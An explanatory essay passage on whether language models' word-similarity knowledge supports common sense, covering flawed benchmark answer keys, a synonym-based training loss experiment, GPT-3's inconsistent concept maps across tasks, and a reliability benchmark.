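The official answers can be wrong too, and a model would have to give those wrong answers to get a perfect score. In *Plausibly Problematic Questions in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2024) collected 5,000 plausibility ratings for the answers to 250 questions from two common-sense benchmarks. For more than 20% of the questions, the answer that people rated most plausible was not the official one. Many of these questions were ambiguous or had answers that didn't fit them well, and language models' accuracy on them was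 low and varied a lot.

### Training on synonyms

If learning word similarity gives a model common sense, making the model better at similarity should improve its common sense. An experiment in *Learning Concepts, Not Tokens* (Zhang, Jurafsky and Shani, 2026) comes close to testing this.

In ordinary training, only the word that actually comes next counts as correct. If the text reads "this sticker can be placed here", a model gets no credit for predicting "put" or "attached". Zhang and colleagues added a second objective that gives credit for the whole set of synonyms T:

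L = (1 − λ) × [−log p(next word)] + λ × [−log Σ p(t)], where the sum runs over every t in T

If a model gives "placed" a probability of 0.2, "put" 0.2 and "attached" 0.1, the ordinary loss is −log 0.2, or 1.61. The synonym loss adds the three probabilities, which gives −log 0.5, or 0.69. When λ is 0, training is ordinary, and when λ is 1, it uses only the synonym loss for the nouns, verbs and adjectives that have synonym sets. One of the two ways of finding synonyms used cosine similarity to choose which words the model would learn to treat as equivalent. It took the model's 100 most probable words and kept up to ten whose contextual vectors had a cosine of at least 0.75 with the original word's.

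The researchers gave this extra training to nine models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. For comparison, they trained other copies to predict only the next word, on random sets of words in place of synonyms, or on extra copies of the text with synonyms swapped in. The models trained on synonyms matched people's judgments of how similar two sentences are better than any of the comparison models did. They also did better on ARC and OpenBookQA, which consist mainly of school science questions.

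Models trained to group words with similar meanings did no better than models with ordinary training on HellaSwag, WinoGrande and PIQA, three tests of common sense. WinoGrande tests whether a model can identify what an ambiguous expression in a sentence refers to. *Watson & Holmes* (2026) describes PIQA as a test of everyday actions and of the shape, material and intended use of objects. Zhang and colleagues suggest that grouping similar words helps with science questions because they depend on explicit facts and vocabulary, while common sense depends more on unstated expectations about objects and situations, which synonyms don't capture. For example, knowing that "sweater" and "jumper" mean the same thing doesn't help predict what happens when you fill one with water.

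This is fairly direct evidence against the claim that better word similarity brings better common sense, because the same training improved similarity and left common sense unchanged. But the extra training used only about 2 million words and word pieces, and the models had already learned a great deal about similarity. They might have needed that information to reach their original scores on HellaSwag and PIQA but gained nothing from more of it. HellaSwag's flaws also make it poor at detecting small improvements. Still, the experiment suggests that these models don't lack information about similarity.

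### Whether a model's concepts stay the same

A language model computes its vectors from the surrounding text, so the similarity it assigns to "lizard" and "snake" might change with the wording of the question. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2023) examined this with 15 tools and 15 reptiles and amphibians.

The researchers measured similarity in three ways. In one task, people listed the features of each of 30 concepts, and raters checked which features were true of which concepts. In another, people chose which of two words was closer in meaning to a third. In the last, they rated the similarity of pairs from 1 to 7. GPT-3 did the same tasks. The researchers turned each set of answers into a map of the concepts and measured how much of the variation in distances on one map the distances on the others could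 explain.

| Tasks compared | People | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Features and choices | 96% | 72% |
| Features and ratings | 84% | less than half |
| Choices and ratings | 72% | less than half |

People's maps agreed well, even though the features came from Dutch speakers in Belgium and the other answers from Americans some two decades later. GPT-3's maps agreed less. Suresh and colleagues suggest that people have a stable core of concepts that they use in every task, and that a language model may lack one because it computes each vector as a weighted average of the vectors around it. This averaging lets a model tell one sense of "mouse" from another, but it could also make the model's concepts less stable.

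GPT-3's main problem seems to have been with the ratings. The map from its features explained 89% of the variation in the map from people's features, so the model had much of the right information but expressed it poorly on a seven-point scale. Asking models to reason step by step brought their answers closer to people's, but made only some of the models more consistent across tasks. The choice of concepts may also make people look more consistent than they are, because anyone who separates tools from reptiles gets most of the distances roughly right. Suresh and colleagues acknowledge that 30 concepts from two categories are a small sample.

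Later models are much better at the separate tasks. GPT-4 came close to people's judgments both in Trott's study of SimLex-999 and in De Deyne's study of unrelated words. These results weaken the case that language models in general can't rate similarity sensibly. But the two studies used different words and compared GPT-4 with people, so they don't show whether its answers are consistent across tasks.

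Consistency is still a problem even on easy questions, where the best models' answers depend a little on the wording or on chance. In November 2026, Google DeepMind released Humanity's First Exam, which repeats simple questions and varies them slightly to see whether a model keeps getting them right (Levytam, 2026, *Google Launches 'Humanity's First Exam' to Test AI Reliability*). The highest score was 92.4%, from a competitor's model, according to Rojas (2026) in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*.
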